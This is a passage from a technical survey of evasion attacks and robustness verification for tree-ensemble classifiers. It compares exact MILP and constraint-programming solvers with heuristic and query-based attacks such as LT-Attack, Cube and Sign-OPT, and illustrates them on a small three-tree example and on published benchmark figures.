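No other branches remain, so 2 is optimal. In larger problems, the solver can also discard a branch when the optimal value of its relaxation is at least the size of the best evasion found so far. If neither rule applies, the solver branches again on another variable. Each new variable can double the number of branches, so the method can take exponential time.

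Branching on p₁ first would have been slower. The branch p₁ = 0 still has a relaxed optimum of 4/3, with p₂ = 2/3, so the solver would have to branch again. Fixing p₂ at 0 also fixed p₁, because of the order constraint. Mišić gives this as a reason to use variables of the form "a is below this threshold" instead of "a is in this interval". Setting an interval variable to 0 rules out only one interval, which makes the search less balanced.

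Throughout the search, the size of the best evasion found so far is an upper bound on r*, and the lowest relaxed objective value among the open branches is a lower bound. A solver that runs out of time therefore still gives a range for r*.

### Why the relaxation is loose

The relaxed solution with p₁ = p₂ = 1/3 is a mixture of one-third of the original input (3, 3) and two-thirds of the evasion (5, 3). Its score is 1/3 × (−4) + 2/3 × 2 = 0, which just satisfies the misclassification constraint, and its objective value is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. The mixture doesn't correspond to any real input, but any linear description of the trees that allows both points also allows every mixture of them, so describing each tree more precisely would not exclude it.

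Under L∞ the relaxation is even looser, with an optimum of 2/3 against a true value of 2. The solution mixes one-third of (5, 3) with two-thirds of (3, 4). The second point is not an evasion, since its score is −1, but the average score is again 0. On average, a and b each change by 2/3. The variable t only has to be at least as large as these averages, so spreading fractional changes over many features keeps the objective low.

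The usual alternative to this encoding would give an even looser relaxation. It keeps a as a variable and switches constraints on and off with a large constant M, for example a ≥ 5 − M(1 − u₂). With M = 1,000, this requires a ≥ 5 if u₂ = 1 and practically nothing if u₂ = 0. But in the relaxation, u₂ can be as high as 0.998 while a stays at 3, so nearly the full value of the leaf counts without any change to a. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid such "big-M" constants by linking leaves directly to tests. In their program, u₂ = 0.998 means p₂ = 0.002, and the change in a then counts as at least 1.996.

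Chen and colleagues measured how loose the relaxation is on trained boosted trees, using the L∞ norm and features scaled from 0 to 1. They ran the experiments on Intel Xeon Platinum 8160 processors. The table below gives averages per input for some of their datasets. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset with 10.5 million training examples.

| Dataset | True r* | Relaxed bound | Exact solve | Relaxation only |
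|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.210 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.009 s |
| diabetes | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.061 s | 0.026 s |
| Digits, 2 vs. 6 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 23 s | 11.6 s |
| MNIST (all ten digits) | 0.011 | 0.003 | 367 s | 332 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 1,150 s | 898 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 50 min |

The relaxed bound is less than a third of r* on every dataset, and on HIGGS it is an eighth. It also saves little time on the large models. For a digit, computing the relaxed bound of 0.003 takes 332 seconds and finding the true value takes 35 seconds more, so a defender might as well find the true value.

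The relaxation can be much more useful when the distance is fixed in advance. Suppose we ask whether any evasion exists within L∞ distance 1.5 of (3, 3). Then a is at most 4.5, so p₂ must be 1, and the relaxation has no solution, as the branch above showed. A single linear program therefore certifies the input at this distance, and the same argument works for every distance below 2. The mixtures that made the bound so low relied on points beyond the allowed distance, so they are now ruled out. *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023) describes a similar use of relaxations to bound how far a model's output can move near a given input when an exact answer would take too long.

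### How solve times grow

The exact solver's times in the table range from about a hundredth of a second to over an hour per input. Chen and colleagues averaged over 500 inputs for the small models, but used 50 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HIGGS because the solver was slow. At 68 minutes each, 500 HIGGS inputs would take more than three weeks.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements in 2020 on the same standard models, using the commercial solver Gurobi with 20 threads. They report L∞ times similar to the earlier ones, at 0.013 seconds for breast-cancer, 375 seconds for MNIST and 52 minutes for HIGGS. Solving under L2 was much faster on MNIST, at 32.5 seconds, and on Fashion-MNIST, at 49 seconds compared with 15 minutes under L∞. The looseness of the L∞ relaxation may be part of the reason, since a looser lower bound usually takes more branching to close the gap to the optimum.

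Models trained to resist attacks usually take longer to solve. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average L∞ time rose from 6.25 to 20 minutes on MNIST and from 52 to 73 minutes on HIGGS. One likely cause is that the smallest evasion of a robust model is further away, so the solver has to rule out many more combinations of test outcomes. But Chen and colleagues found the robust HIGGS model slightly faster to solve than the standard one, at 59 minutes against 68.

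Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran the same MILP with the open-source solver SCIP on single cores of AMD EPYC 7543 processors. They checked only whether an evasion exists within a fixed L∞ distance, which is potentially much easier than finding the nearest one. They tested random forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths from 3 to 9. The solve time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees reduced the solve time by a factor of between 10 and more than 1,000.

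Gerlach and colleagues also found boosted trees about ten times faster to verify than random forests. In L2 tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, random forests were faster, taking 4.6 seconds on MNIST and 7.4 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, about a seventh of the time boosted trees took. The two comparisons use different datasets, norms and solvers, and neither holds model size fixed. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each training method, and they say it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size. These results don't show that either kind of ensemble is inherently easier for a MILP solver.

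### Warm starts and an unsolved model

A solver can start from an evasion that a faster attack has already found, which is called a warm start. The distance to that evasion is an upper bound on the smallest distance, so the solver can immediately discard branches that cannot contain a closer one. Gerlach and colleagues use a version of this when they test several distances in turn, storing the nearest evasion found so far for each input and starting the next check from it.

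Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted model of 1,000 trees, with depth up to 6, against L0 attacks by adding evading inputs to the training data in every round of boosting. Gurobi had solved the evasion problem for their ordinary boosted model, which had 1,000 trees of depth 4, but it had not finished on the hardened model after a day on a six-core 3.2 GHz Xeon. They then gave the solver a warm start from the result of their own fast attack, stopped it after an hour and reported the best evasion it had found.

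Their figures for the hardened model are therefore upper bounds on r*, while those for the ordinary boosted trees are exact. The hardened model could look more robust than it is because the solver did not have time to find smaller evasions, which matters when ranking models by robustness. A warm start can't fix this, because it only supplies an upper bound. The lower bound still has to come from the relaxation and branching.

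### Tighter programs for the same trees

Two programs can have the same whole-number solutions but very different relaxations, and the one that allows fewer fractional solutions is called tighter. Much of the work on tighter programs for trees comes from operations research, where the aim is usually to maximise an ensemble's output. The tree constraints are the same in the evasion problem, so the same ideas apply, but solve times may differ from those reported.

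Both Kantchelian et al. and Mišić already use a fairly tight form, because their constraints bound the sum of all leaf variables on one side of a test. A standard alternative bounds each leaf separately. In a tree with two levels of tests, the separate bounds allow the root test and two leaves on the left to each have the value 1/2, which puts all of the tree's weight on the left although the root is only half "yes". The bound on the sum excludes this solution. Mišić proves that the relaxation with sums is never weaker than the alternative, and finds it much faster to solve in practice.

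Biggs and Perakis show that even this form has unnecessary fractional solutions when a tree tests the same feature more than once. In their example, a tree splits a feature at 5 and then splits the lower part at 2. If the original value is 0, reaching the middle leaf requires a change of 2 and reaching the upper leaf a change of 5. A half-and-half mixture of these leaves should therefore require a change of 3.5. But the relaxation also lets the test "below 2" be half true, even though the leaf below 2 has no weight, and this reduces the required change to 2.5. They restore the 3.5 by adding a constraint that the middle leaf's variable can't exceed the difference between the two test variables, and call the resulting program *elbow*. Another of their programs, *expset*, adds more leaves to each sum and has no fractional corner solutions if the ensemble has only one feature.

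Their third program drops the test variables and keeps a variable for each feature's value. This value must lie between two averages weighted by the leaf variables, one of the lower ends of the leaf boxes and one of the upper ends. For a single tree this program is ideal, meaning that every corner of the relaxation is a whole-number solution, so a linear program alone gives the answer. The program is no longer ideal once it combines several trees or adds other constraints, and a misclassification constraint is enough to bring back mixtures like those above.

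They timed these programs in Gurobi on a MacBook Pro with an eight-core i9 processor, maximising the output of random forests with one to five features and about 2,900 leaves per tree. With 32 trees, the third program failed to finish within 30 minutes in 32% of cases, compared with 76% for Mišić's. It was three to four times faster on average. Tighter relaxations did not always save time. *Expset* had tighter relaxations than Mišić's program but was significantly slower, perhaps because its constraints contain so many variables. A big-M program also beat Mišić's at 16 trees, averaging 628 seconds compared with 1,111. On real data about concrete and wine, Mišić's program was sometimes the fastest when there were more features. The gains are largest for few trees and few features, so they may be small for a digit classifier with hundreds of trees and 784 pixels.

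Parmentier and Vidal instead reduce the number of binary variables in OCEAN, their program for finding counterfactual explanations. An input passes through only one test at each depth of a tree, so one binary variable per depth can record whether it goes left or right. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests but needs only ten of these variables. Continuous variables track the path through the tree and keep the feature values consistent across trees. On datasets with more than fifty features and ensembles of hundreds of trees, OCEAN found optimal solutions within seconds.

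For ensembles that are still too large, Mišić leaves out most of the constraints at first. The solver solves the smaller program, checks which omitted constraints the solution violates by a quick walk down each tree, adds those constraints, and continues. One can also ignore all tests below a certain depth, so that any leaf under the node reached at that depth can be selected. In an evasion problem, removing constraints cannot raise the optimum, so a truncated program gives a valid lower bound on r*.

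### Constraint programming

The most recent comparison of exact solvers suggests that a MILP is often not the best choice. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constraint program called CPCF for the same minimisation problem. It uses one integer variable per numerical feature for the interval the feature lies in, and looks up the distance to each interval in a list. In the example, a has the intervals 0, 1 and 2, with L1 distances of 0, 1 and 2, and b has three intervals with distances of 0, 0.5 and 1. Logical rules replace the linear constraints on leaves. For instance, if x′ reaches the +2 leaf of tree 3, a must be in interval 1 or 2 and b in interval 0.

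After each decision, a constraint solver removes values that have become impossible. Suppose it tries the +2 leaf of tree 2, which requires b to be at least 4. This rules out the +2 leaf of tree 3, whose best remaining value is −1. Tree 1 must then give +1, because −2 + 2 − 1 is negative. That requires a to be at least 5, which leaves only the −2 leaf in tree 3. This one decision determines the whole solution, with a score of 1 and an objective value of 3, without any fractional values.

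Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF, running on Google's CP-SAT solver, with OCEAN on Gurobi 12 and with two methods based on logic solvers. CPCF performed best overall across ten tabular datasets and three types of ensemble. OCEAN was competitive when trees contribute numerical scores instead of votes and each feature has a moderate number of thresholds, especially on solving time alone. Building the program also takes time, but much of the program can be reused when many inputs are tested against the same model. One of the logic-based methods did particularly well on moderately sized random forests in which each tree casts a single vote.

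None of these datasets has more than 59 features after encoding, so the comparison doesn't show whether constraint programming would also be faster on images, where the MILP takes minutes per input. For tabular models such as those used in credit scoring, the comparison is a strong reason to try a constraint solver before concluding that an exact answer is infeasible to compute.

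## Greedy and local-search attacks that read the model

Heuristic attacks search only a small part of the input space. Some are thousands of times faster than a MILP solver because they don't try to prove that they have found the smallest evasion. How far their result lies above r* depends on where the search gets stuck.

### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues use coordinate descent as a fast attack for models on which their MILP takes too long. The attack aims for a small L0 distance. At each step it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest toward the other class, and it stops once the predicted class changes.

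Most of the computation goes into finding the best change. The score depends only on which interval each feature lies in, so there are about as many candidate changes as there are tests in the ensemble. An attacker could run every candidate through every tree, but this would repeat nearly the same traversals thousands of times.

*Symbolic prediction* instead sends a single, partly specified input down each tree. It stands for all inputs that differ from x in at most one feature. At each test, the algorithm follows every branch that such an input could take, and records which feature has to change and the interval it must lie in. It drops any branch that needs a second changed feature. At each leaf that requires a change, it notes the feature, the interval and the difference from the tree's current output. For the input (3, 3), the three example trees give:

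| Tree | Feature | Interval | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a ≥ 5 | +3 |
| 2 | b | b ≥ 4 | +3 |
| 3 | a | a ≥ 4 | +3 |

Tree 3 also has a −2 leaf, but reaching it from (3, 3) requires both a ≥ 4 and b ≥ 3.5, so the algorithm drops it. Finally, the algorithm sorts the interval ends for each feature and adds up the changes that apply. Raising a to between 4 and 5 gains 3, while raising it to 5 or more gains 6, with 3 from tree 1 and 3 from tree 3. Raising a to 5 or more therefore moves the score from −4 to +2, and the attack succeeds in one step.

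For an ensemble with K trees and |f| tests in total, brute force takes O(|f| K log(|f|/K)) time per step and symbolic prediction takes O(|f| log |f|). The two formulas differ only by roughly a factor of K, although Kantchelian and colleagues call the improvement exponential. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, the ratio is about 280. This speedup was enough for them to generate more than 11 million attacked inputs, which they used to harden their boosted model in a method they call adversarial boosting.

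Coordinate descent gets stuck when features matter only in combination. Suppose a tree outputs +1 if p ≥ 1 and q ≥ 1, and −1 otherwise. From (0, 0), no single change affects the output, and symbolic prediction drops the +1 leaf because it needs two changes. The published loop has no rule for this case, so it could keep changing features without ever finding the evasion. A sum of stumps has no such combinations, so the greedy choice gives the true L0 minimum. The attack also ignores the size of each change, since a = 5 and a = 5,000 give the same score and the same L0 distance. Its results are therefore poor estimates of r* in the other norms.

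### Random jumps to the edge of the budget

Andriushchenko and Hein designed their Cube attack to generate adversarial inputs quickly under L∞, using only the model's score. Given a budget ε, each round selects each feature with probability one half and moves it up or down by 2ε at random. Cube then clips any feature outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. It keeps the new input if the score has moved toward the other class and otherwise returns to the old one.

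A jump of 2ε always reaches the edge of the range, so every feature that Cube changes ends up exactly ε above or below its original value, except that pixels stop at 0 and 1. Cube never tries the values in between, so it can miss an easy evasion. For example, the input (9, 3) in the three-tree example has a score of +2 and belongs to class 1. Raising b to 3.5 moves it into the strip with score −2, so r* is 0.5. Cube can find this evasion with a budget of 0.5, but with a budget of 2 it can set b only to 1, 3 or 5 and a only to 7, 9 or 11, and all these combinations are in class 1.

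So Cube can fail with a larger budget after succeeding with a smaller one. This is a problem when using Cube to estimate a distance, because the usual method is to run it inside a binary search over ε. For (9, 3), a binary search between 0 and 10 would settle just above 4, eight times the true r*, because that is where lowering a below 5 starts to work.

Andriushchenko and Hein think such cases are unlikely when ε is small. They compared robust accuracy as estimated by Cube with the exact value from a MILP, using boosted trees of depth 4. The attack ran for 20 rounds after each new tree, starting from the changes it had found for the smaller ensemble. Some of their results are:

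| Training | Task | ε | Cube's estimate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Digits, 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary | Digits, 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 40.9% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary | Sandals vs. sneakers | 0.1 | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | Traffic signs | 8/255 | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| On Cube's examples | Traffic signs | 8/255 | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Cube's estimate was within 0.3 percentage points of the exact value on all eight datasets for models trained with the paper's own robust method. For ordinary models it was sometimes far off. On the digits 1 and 5, Cube's estimate was that the model withstands the attack on two images in five, but the true figure is below one in ten. The results don't show how much of the error comes from the values Cube skips and how much comes from its limited number of random tries.

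The traffic-sign results also show that a weak attack can rank models in the wrong order. Training on Cube's examples lowered the model's robust accuracy from 94.0% to 91.6%, but the model appeared very slightly more robust when evaluated with Cube.

This is a reason for caution about a more recent result from *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests random forests and XGBoost models with Square Attack, another random search that uses only scores. It then retrains the models on inputs produced by the same attack. For XGBoost on phishing data, the robustness index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of that gain could be specific to the attack used in training. On a network-intrusion dataset, the index rose by only 0.075 under Square Attack, but it also rose by 0.045 and 0.081 under two attacks not used in training, which is better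 evidence that the model itself had improved.

### Searching near the training data

Another quick way to find an evasion is to search where the model is known to predict the other class. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) uses the training data to find these places. Its region-based attack applies to any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions with a constant prediction in each, including trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

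The exact version visits every region with a different prediction, solves a small convex program to find the point in each region closest to x, and returns the closest point overall. This is fast for a single tree, but a large ensemble has far too many leaf tuples to check, even though Yang and colleagues find that most are invalid for forests trained on real data.

The approximate version therefore searches only a fixed number of regions. It picks the training points nearest to x that have a different label, looks up the region containing each one, and finds the point in each region closest to x. Yang and colleagues argue that the result is always a valid evasion, because each region contains a training point with a different label. This holds only if the model classifies that training point correctly, so an attacker should also check the prediction.

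The attack's result depends heavily on which regions contain data. Suppose the only training point in class 1 is (7, 6). Its region in the example is a ≥ 5, b ≥ 4, and the nearest point to (3, 3) in that region is (5, 4), at L1 distance 3. If the training point were (6, 2) instead, the attack would find (5, 3), which is optimal.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack under L∞ on nine small datasets, after reducing images to 25 features. On single trees, where the exact version gives r*, two other heuristics overestimated it by between 15% and a factor of five. On random forests, the approximate version with 100 regions found smaller evasions than a hard-label attack on five of the nine datasets. They couldn't compare either attack with r* because exact attacks on these forests were infeasible.

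Zhang and colleagues later ran the approximate version on large boosted ensembles, where it performed very badly. On handwritten digits, its average L∞ distance was 0.983, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white, while the true r* was 0.014. The likely reason is that hundreds of trees cut the space into tiny regions, and the attack searches only the regions that contain a training point. Even the point closest to x in such a region is almost identical to the training image, and an image of another digit usually has at least one pixel that is black where x is white. The attack skips the many regions between x and that image that contain no training points.

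### Moving between leaf tuples

Zhang and colleagues designed LT-Attack (short for "leaf tuple") to search these empty regions too. It starts from an input that already evades the model and moves it closer to x in steps. Each step replaces the current leaf tuple with a neighbour, a valid tuple that differs from it in exactly one tree's leaf (Hamming distance 1). Among the neighbours with the wrong class, the attack picks the one whose box is closest to x. It stops when none is closer than the current tuple.

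The neighbourhood is a compromise between two simpler ideas. One is to move the input into the box of every other leaf of every tree in turn, regardless of which leaves it then reaches in the remaining trees. This searches more widely, but each move requires running the whole model again. The other is to cross the nearest threshold of one feature at a time, which takes little computation but gets stuck easily. The table below gives the average L2 distance and time per input on ordinary boosted trees.

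| Dataset | Any other leaf | One feature at a time | LT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.081 in 2.37 s | 0.229 in 0.069 s | 0.108 in 0.105 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.080 in 3.93 s | 0.181 in 0.061 s | 0.096 in 0.224 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.008 in 3.17 s | 0.011 in 0.023 s | 0.009 in 0.031 s |

LT-Attack is fast partly because it can ignore most of the trees. Suppose the current point x′ is the point in its box nearest to x. To get closer, at least one feature must move toward x, but x′ is already at the end of the box's interval for that feature. Some tree's leaf box sets that end, so the feature can't move past it unless that tree switches to another leaf. A neighbour changes the leaf of only one tree, so a neighbour closer to x must change a tree whose leaf box has an edge at x′. Zhang and colleagues call these the bound trees. On average, there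 are 125 among the 400 trees considered for a digit, and fewer than 14 among 300 for HIGGS.

For each bound tree, the attack intersects the current leaf boxes of all the other trees, then walks down that tree to find the leaves that overlap the intersection. Each such leaf gives a valid tuple. The intersection of hundreds of boxes is small, so few of the tree's thresholds fall inside it and few leaves overlap it.

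The attack also avoids recomputing what has not changed. For each feature, it keeps sorted lists of the lower and upper ends of all current leaf boxes, so removing one tree's box means deleting a few entries. A leaf at depth l limits at most l features, so each update takes O(l log K) time for K trees. To get the new score, the attack adds the difference between two leaf values to the old score, and it updates the distance in at most l features. For a digit, the attack examines about 368 neighbours per step and takes about 159 steps. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each step takes about as much computation as running the model once.

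### Where LT-Attack stops

Suppose LT-Attack tries to evade the example model from (3, 3) under L1, and its starting point is in the cell a ≥ 5, b ≥ 4. The score there is +1, and the nearest point to x is (5, 4), at distance 3. Tree 1 sets the edge at a = 5 and tree 2 sets the edge at b = 4. Tree 3's leaf has the box a ≥ 4, b ≥ 3.5, with no edge at (5, 4), so it is not a bound tree. This leaves two neighbours:

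- Switching tree 1 to its other leaf gives the cell with a between 4 and 5 and b ≥ 4. The score is −2.
- Switching tree 2 gives the cell with a ≥ 5 and b between 3.5 and 4. The score is also −2.

Neither is an evasion, so the attack stops at distance 3. The optimum, (5, 3), is at distance 2, but the attack can reach it only by changing the leaves of trees 2 and 3 together. If it changes tree 2's leaf first, the point lands in the negative strip and is no longer misclassified. The attack would need to search neighbours at Hamming distance 2 to jump over the strip.

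The point (5, 4) is also optimal under L∞, but an attack that stopped there under L2 would overestimate r* by about 12%.

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee that extends somewhat beyond the final tuple's immediate neighbours. It covers the leaves of all neighbours that are closer to x than the final tuple, whatever their class. No valid combination of these leaves gives a closer evasion, even if it changes many trees at once.

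If such a combination existed, it would change several leaves and still have the wrong class. Making only the change that is best for the attacker would then also give an evasion. If that change moves the score in the attacker's favour or leaves it the same, the class stays wrong. If it moves the score against the attacker, so do all the others, and making it alone moves the score less than making them all, so the class still stays wrong. The single change also brings the point closer to x, because every changed leaf came from a closer neighbour. The attack would therefore have taken that step instead of stopping.

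In the example, the two closer neighbours contribute both leaves of trees 1 and 2, but only the −2 leaf of tree 3. The only new combination is the cell with a between 4 and 5 and b between 3.5 and 4, where the score is −5. The guarantee does not cover the optimum, because the optimum uses tree 3's +2 leaf, which is not in the collection.

The attack runs from 20 random starts and keeps the best result, which reduces the risk of a bad stopping point. For each start, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every feature of x until the class changes, then uses a binary search to move the point back toward x. For (3, 3), about four in five of the noisy points that evade the model have b below 3.5, and those starts lead to the optimum, so all 20 starts would almost never fail together. In a model with hundreds of features, random noise may be much less likely to reach a good starting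 region.

When the attack gets stuck, it slightly changes a random tenth of the features and continues if it finds a closer evasion within 300 tries.

Pixels have only 256 possible values, so many trees test a pixel at the same threshold, and crossing it changes several leaves at once. The strict definition would not count the result as a neighbour, so LT-Attack allows a step to change several trees if a single threshold causes all the changes. This does not help in the example, where trees 2 and 3 split b at different thresholds, 4 and 3.5. If both split it at 4, there would be no strip, and the attack could step straight from (5, 4) into the better cell.

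Zhang and colleagues also turned off the random changes and measured how far the attack's stopping points are from the true optimum. On the two smallest datasets, the attack reached the optimal tuple for at least half of the inputs. The stopping point and the optimum had different leaves in 33 of 400 trees for the median digit, and in 23 of 300 for the median HIGGS input. They estimate that moving from the stopping point to the optimum, while staying in the wrong class and never getting farther from x, would require changing the leaves of about 7 or 8 trees in a single step. Enumerating all such steps would be far too slow.

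### Results against the exact solver

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks with a MILP on ordinary boosted trees. The table gives average L∞ distances, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and average times per input.

| Dataset | Exact r* | LT-Attack | Cube | Region-based | LT-Attack time | MILP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.247 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
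| diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.002 s | 0.084 s |
| Digits, 2 vs. 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.963 | 0.222 s | 28.7 s |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.983 | 0.237 s | 375 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.607 | 0.370 s | 15 min |
| covtype (forest cover) | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.036 s | 52 min |

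LT-Attack was the best heuristic on every dataset. On HIGGS it matched the exact MILP result to three decimal places and was about 87,000 times faster. On the two large image datasets, its distances were about twice the true minimum. These ratios are approximate because Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on 500 inputs but the MILP on only 50 for the slowest models.

The gap was smaller under L2, where LT-Attack overestimated r* by 67% on MNIST and 49% on Fashion-MNIST. On random forests it was close to optimal, with an average L2 distance at most 7% above the minimum on all nine datasets. On MNIST it was 80 times faster than the MILP. Some of these forests were not very accurate (90.7% on MNIST and 70.2% on HIGGS), so the attack might do less well on more accurate ones.

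A factor of two on MNIST hardly matters to an attacker, because both changes are too faint to notice. A change of 0.029 is about 7 of the 255 steps between black and white, and the optimum is a little under 4.

The factor of two is a serious error in measuring robustness. An evaluator who trusts the attack would believe that a typical digit withstands changes of up to 0.029, when half that is enough to evade the model. At a budget between the two values, such as 0.02, the attack would miss existing evasions for many inputs, so the estimated robust accuracy would be too high.

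The error can also distort comparisons because it varies between models. On a boosted MNIST model trained to resist attacks, LT-Attack found an average distance of 0.290, only 7% above the true value of 0.270. On the ordinary model, it found 0.029, about twice the true value of 0.014. LT-Attack therefore understates the benefit of robust training, showing a tenfold increase in average r* when the true increase is about nineteenfold.

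A verifier's lower bound can show how much the attack might overestimate r*. For the ordinary MNIST model, a fast verifier gives an average lower bound of 0.011 in about nine seconds per input. The attack gives an average upper bound of 0.029, so the average r* lies between the two. Computing both bounds takes a small fraction of the time the exact solver needs.

### Reusing what earlier attacks found

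LT-Attack and the exact solver both start from scratch for every input, although an evaluation may involve thousands of inputs to the same model. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) observe that attacks on one ensemble tend to change the same few features. Across 10,000 evasions of a digit model and 10,000 of a web spam model, fewer than 10% of each model's features changed in more than 5% of the evasions.

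One method attacks a few hundred inputs, counts how often each feature changes, and fixes all but the most frequently changed features at their original values. On average, it leaves 19% of the features free. Once a feature is fixed, the outcome of every test on it is known, so the method can remove those tests and the branches that have become unreachable. An existing attack then runs on the smaller trees.

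If b stays at 3 in the example, tree 2 shrinks to the constant −1 and tree 3 to a single test, a < 4. A search over a alone quickly finds the evasion at a = 5. Any evasion of the smaller ensemble also works on the full one, because no input with b = 3 reaches the removed branches. But a failed search doesn't prove that no evasion exists. If the method had fixed a at 3 instead, it would have missed this one, because the highest possible score would have been −1.

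Cascioli and colleagues choose the number of free features with a statistical test meant to keep such misses below 25% of inputs with 90% confidence. In practice, misses averaged 6.4%, with a worst case of 11.8%. An evaluator using only the smaller trees would therefore overestimate robust accuracy by about six percentage points on average. To avoid this, a mixed version runs the full search whenever the quick one fails or takes too long.

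They tested both versions on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, using the MILP and Veritas, a heuristic search over compatible leaves. The table gives the range of speedups over the full search.

| Attack and model | Smaller trees only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| MILP, boosted trees | 2.4 to 6.6 times | 1.6 to 5.5 times |
| MILP, random forests | 2.7 to 25.4 times | 1.0 to 7.2 times |
| Veritas, boosted trees | 1.6 to 19.9 times | 1.4 to 3.8 times |
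| Veritas, random forests | 2.9 to 35.9 times | 1.0 to 4.5 times |

The mixed version fell back on the full search for 8% of inputs to boosted trees and 22% of inputs to random forests, which explains why it sometimes saved no time on forests. The method helps little on models with few features, where there is not much to remove. For a large evaluation of boosted trees, the mixed version is the safer choice because it was faster on all ten datasets and still finds an evasion whenever the full search would.

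## Attacks that only query the model, and transferred attacks

LT-Attack and the exact solvers need every threshold and leaf value of the model, while score-based and hard-label attackers see only its answers to queries. Researchers developed most query attacks for neural networks, but these attacks do not use the model's structure, so they also run unchanged on tree ensembles. They find evasions, but often change the input much more than necessary. Some attacks fail almost completely, which an evaluator can easily mistake for robustness.

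### Searching over directions

A hard-label attacker at x learns nothing from small changes, because they all return the same class. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, get around this by searching over directions instead of points. For a direction θ, they define g(θ) as the distance from x to the nearest evasion along that direction:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 such that c(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ c(x).

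The smallest value of g over all directions is r* for the L2 norm. Unlike the predicted class, g is a real number that can change gradually, so an attacker can look for directions that make it smaller.

Their method, the OPT attack, computes g(θ) from class labels alone. It walks outward from x in equal steps until the class changes, then repeatedly halves the last step to locate the boundary. To improve the direction, it adds a small random vector u, scaled by β = 0.005, and measures g again. The estimated gradient is

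ĝ = u · [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β.

OPT averages this estimate over 20 random vectors, moves θ in the opposite direction, and repeats. Computing each value of g takes a separate binary search, so a single step can take hundreds of queries.

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, reduce the number of queries by checking only whether a new direction is better or worse than the old one. They query the point at the old distance g(θ) along the new direction. If that point evades the model, the boundary must be closer in the new direction; otherwise, they assume it is farther away. Sign-OPT combines 200 such comparisons into one step. On neural networks, it needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier hard-label attacks.

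Proofs that these attacks converge assume that g is smooth. Cheng, Le and colleagues plot g for a small boosted-tree classifier and describe it as continuous even though the classifier is not. This does not hold for tree ensembles in general, as the three-tree example shows. Suppose the attacker starts at (3, 3) and moves right, with b rising by a fixed amount for each unit of a:

| Slope of b against a | Nearest evasion | L2 distance |
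|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 3) | 2 |
| 0.24 | (5, 3.48) | 2.06 |
| 0.25 | (7, 4) | 4.12 |
| 0.3 | (6.33, 4) | 3.48 |
| 0.5 | (5, 4) | 2.24 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 2.83 |

At slopes from 0 to just under 0.25, the line enters the lower positive cell at a = 5. At 0.25, it meets a = 5 at b = 3.5, where the negative strip begins, and must cross the whole strip to reach the upper positive cell. An arbitrarily small change of direction therefore doubles the distance, from about 2.06 to about 4.12. As the slope increases further, the distance falls until the slope reaches 0.5. An attack that starts at a slope of 0.3 and follows the decreasing distance ends at (5, 4), where LT-Attack can also get stuck.

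The strip can also cause the shortcut in Sign-OPT to give the wrong answer. At a slope of 0.3, the current distance is 3.48. Suppose the attack tests a slope of 0.2 by querying the point at the same distance, about (6.41, 3.68). This point lies in the strip, so the attack rejects the new direction as worse, although it contains an evasion at distance 2.04. OPT makes a similar mistake because it starts measuring at the old distance and moves outward until the class changes. It would stop at (8, 4) and record a distance of 5.10. In practice, both attacks test much smaller changes of direction, so they would usually not find the better directions.

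Sign-OPT evaluates 100 random directions before it starts and keeps the best one. This would nearly always avoid the trap in two dimensions, but 100 directions cover very little of a 784-pixel input space.

### Boosted trees under the OPT attack

Cheng, Le and colleagues also tested OPT on boosted trees, which they trained with LightGBM. The models were accurate, with 98.09% of handwritten digits classified correctly. The attack's average results were:

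| HIGGS: queries | HIGGS: L2 distance | MNIST: queries | MNIST: L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,229 | 0.346 | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| 11,139 | 0.218 | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| 29,598 | 0.170 | 32,230 | 0.551 |

These results show that an attacker can evade a boosted model without seeing its scores. They don't show how close the attack came to r*, because the comparison didn't include an exact solver. On MNIST, nearly tripling the number of queries from 11,858 to 32,230 reduced the distance by only about 1%. For trees, this could mean either that the attack had nearly reached the optimum, as it would suggest for a smooth problem, or equally that the attack was stuck at a point like (5, 4).

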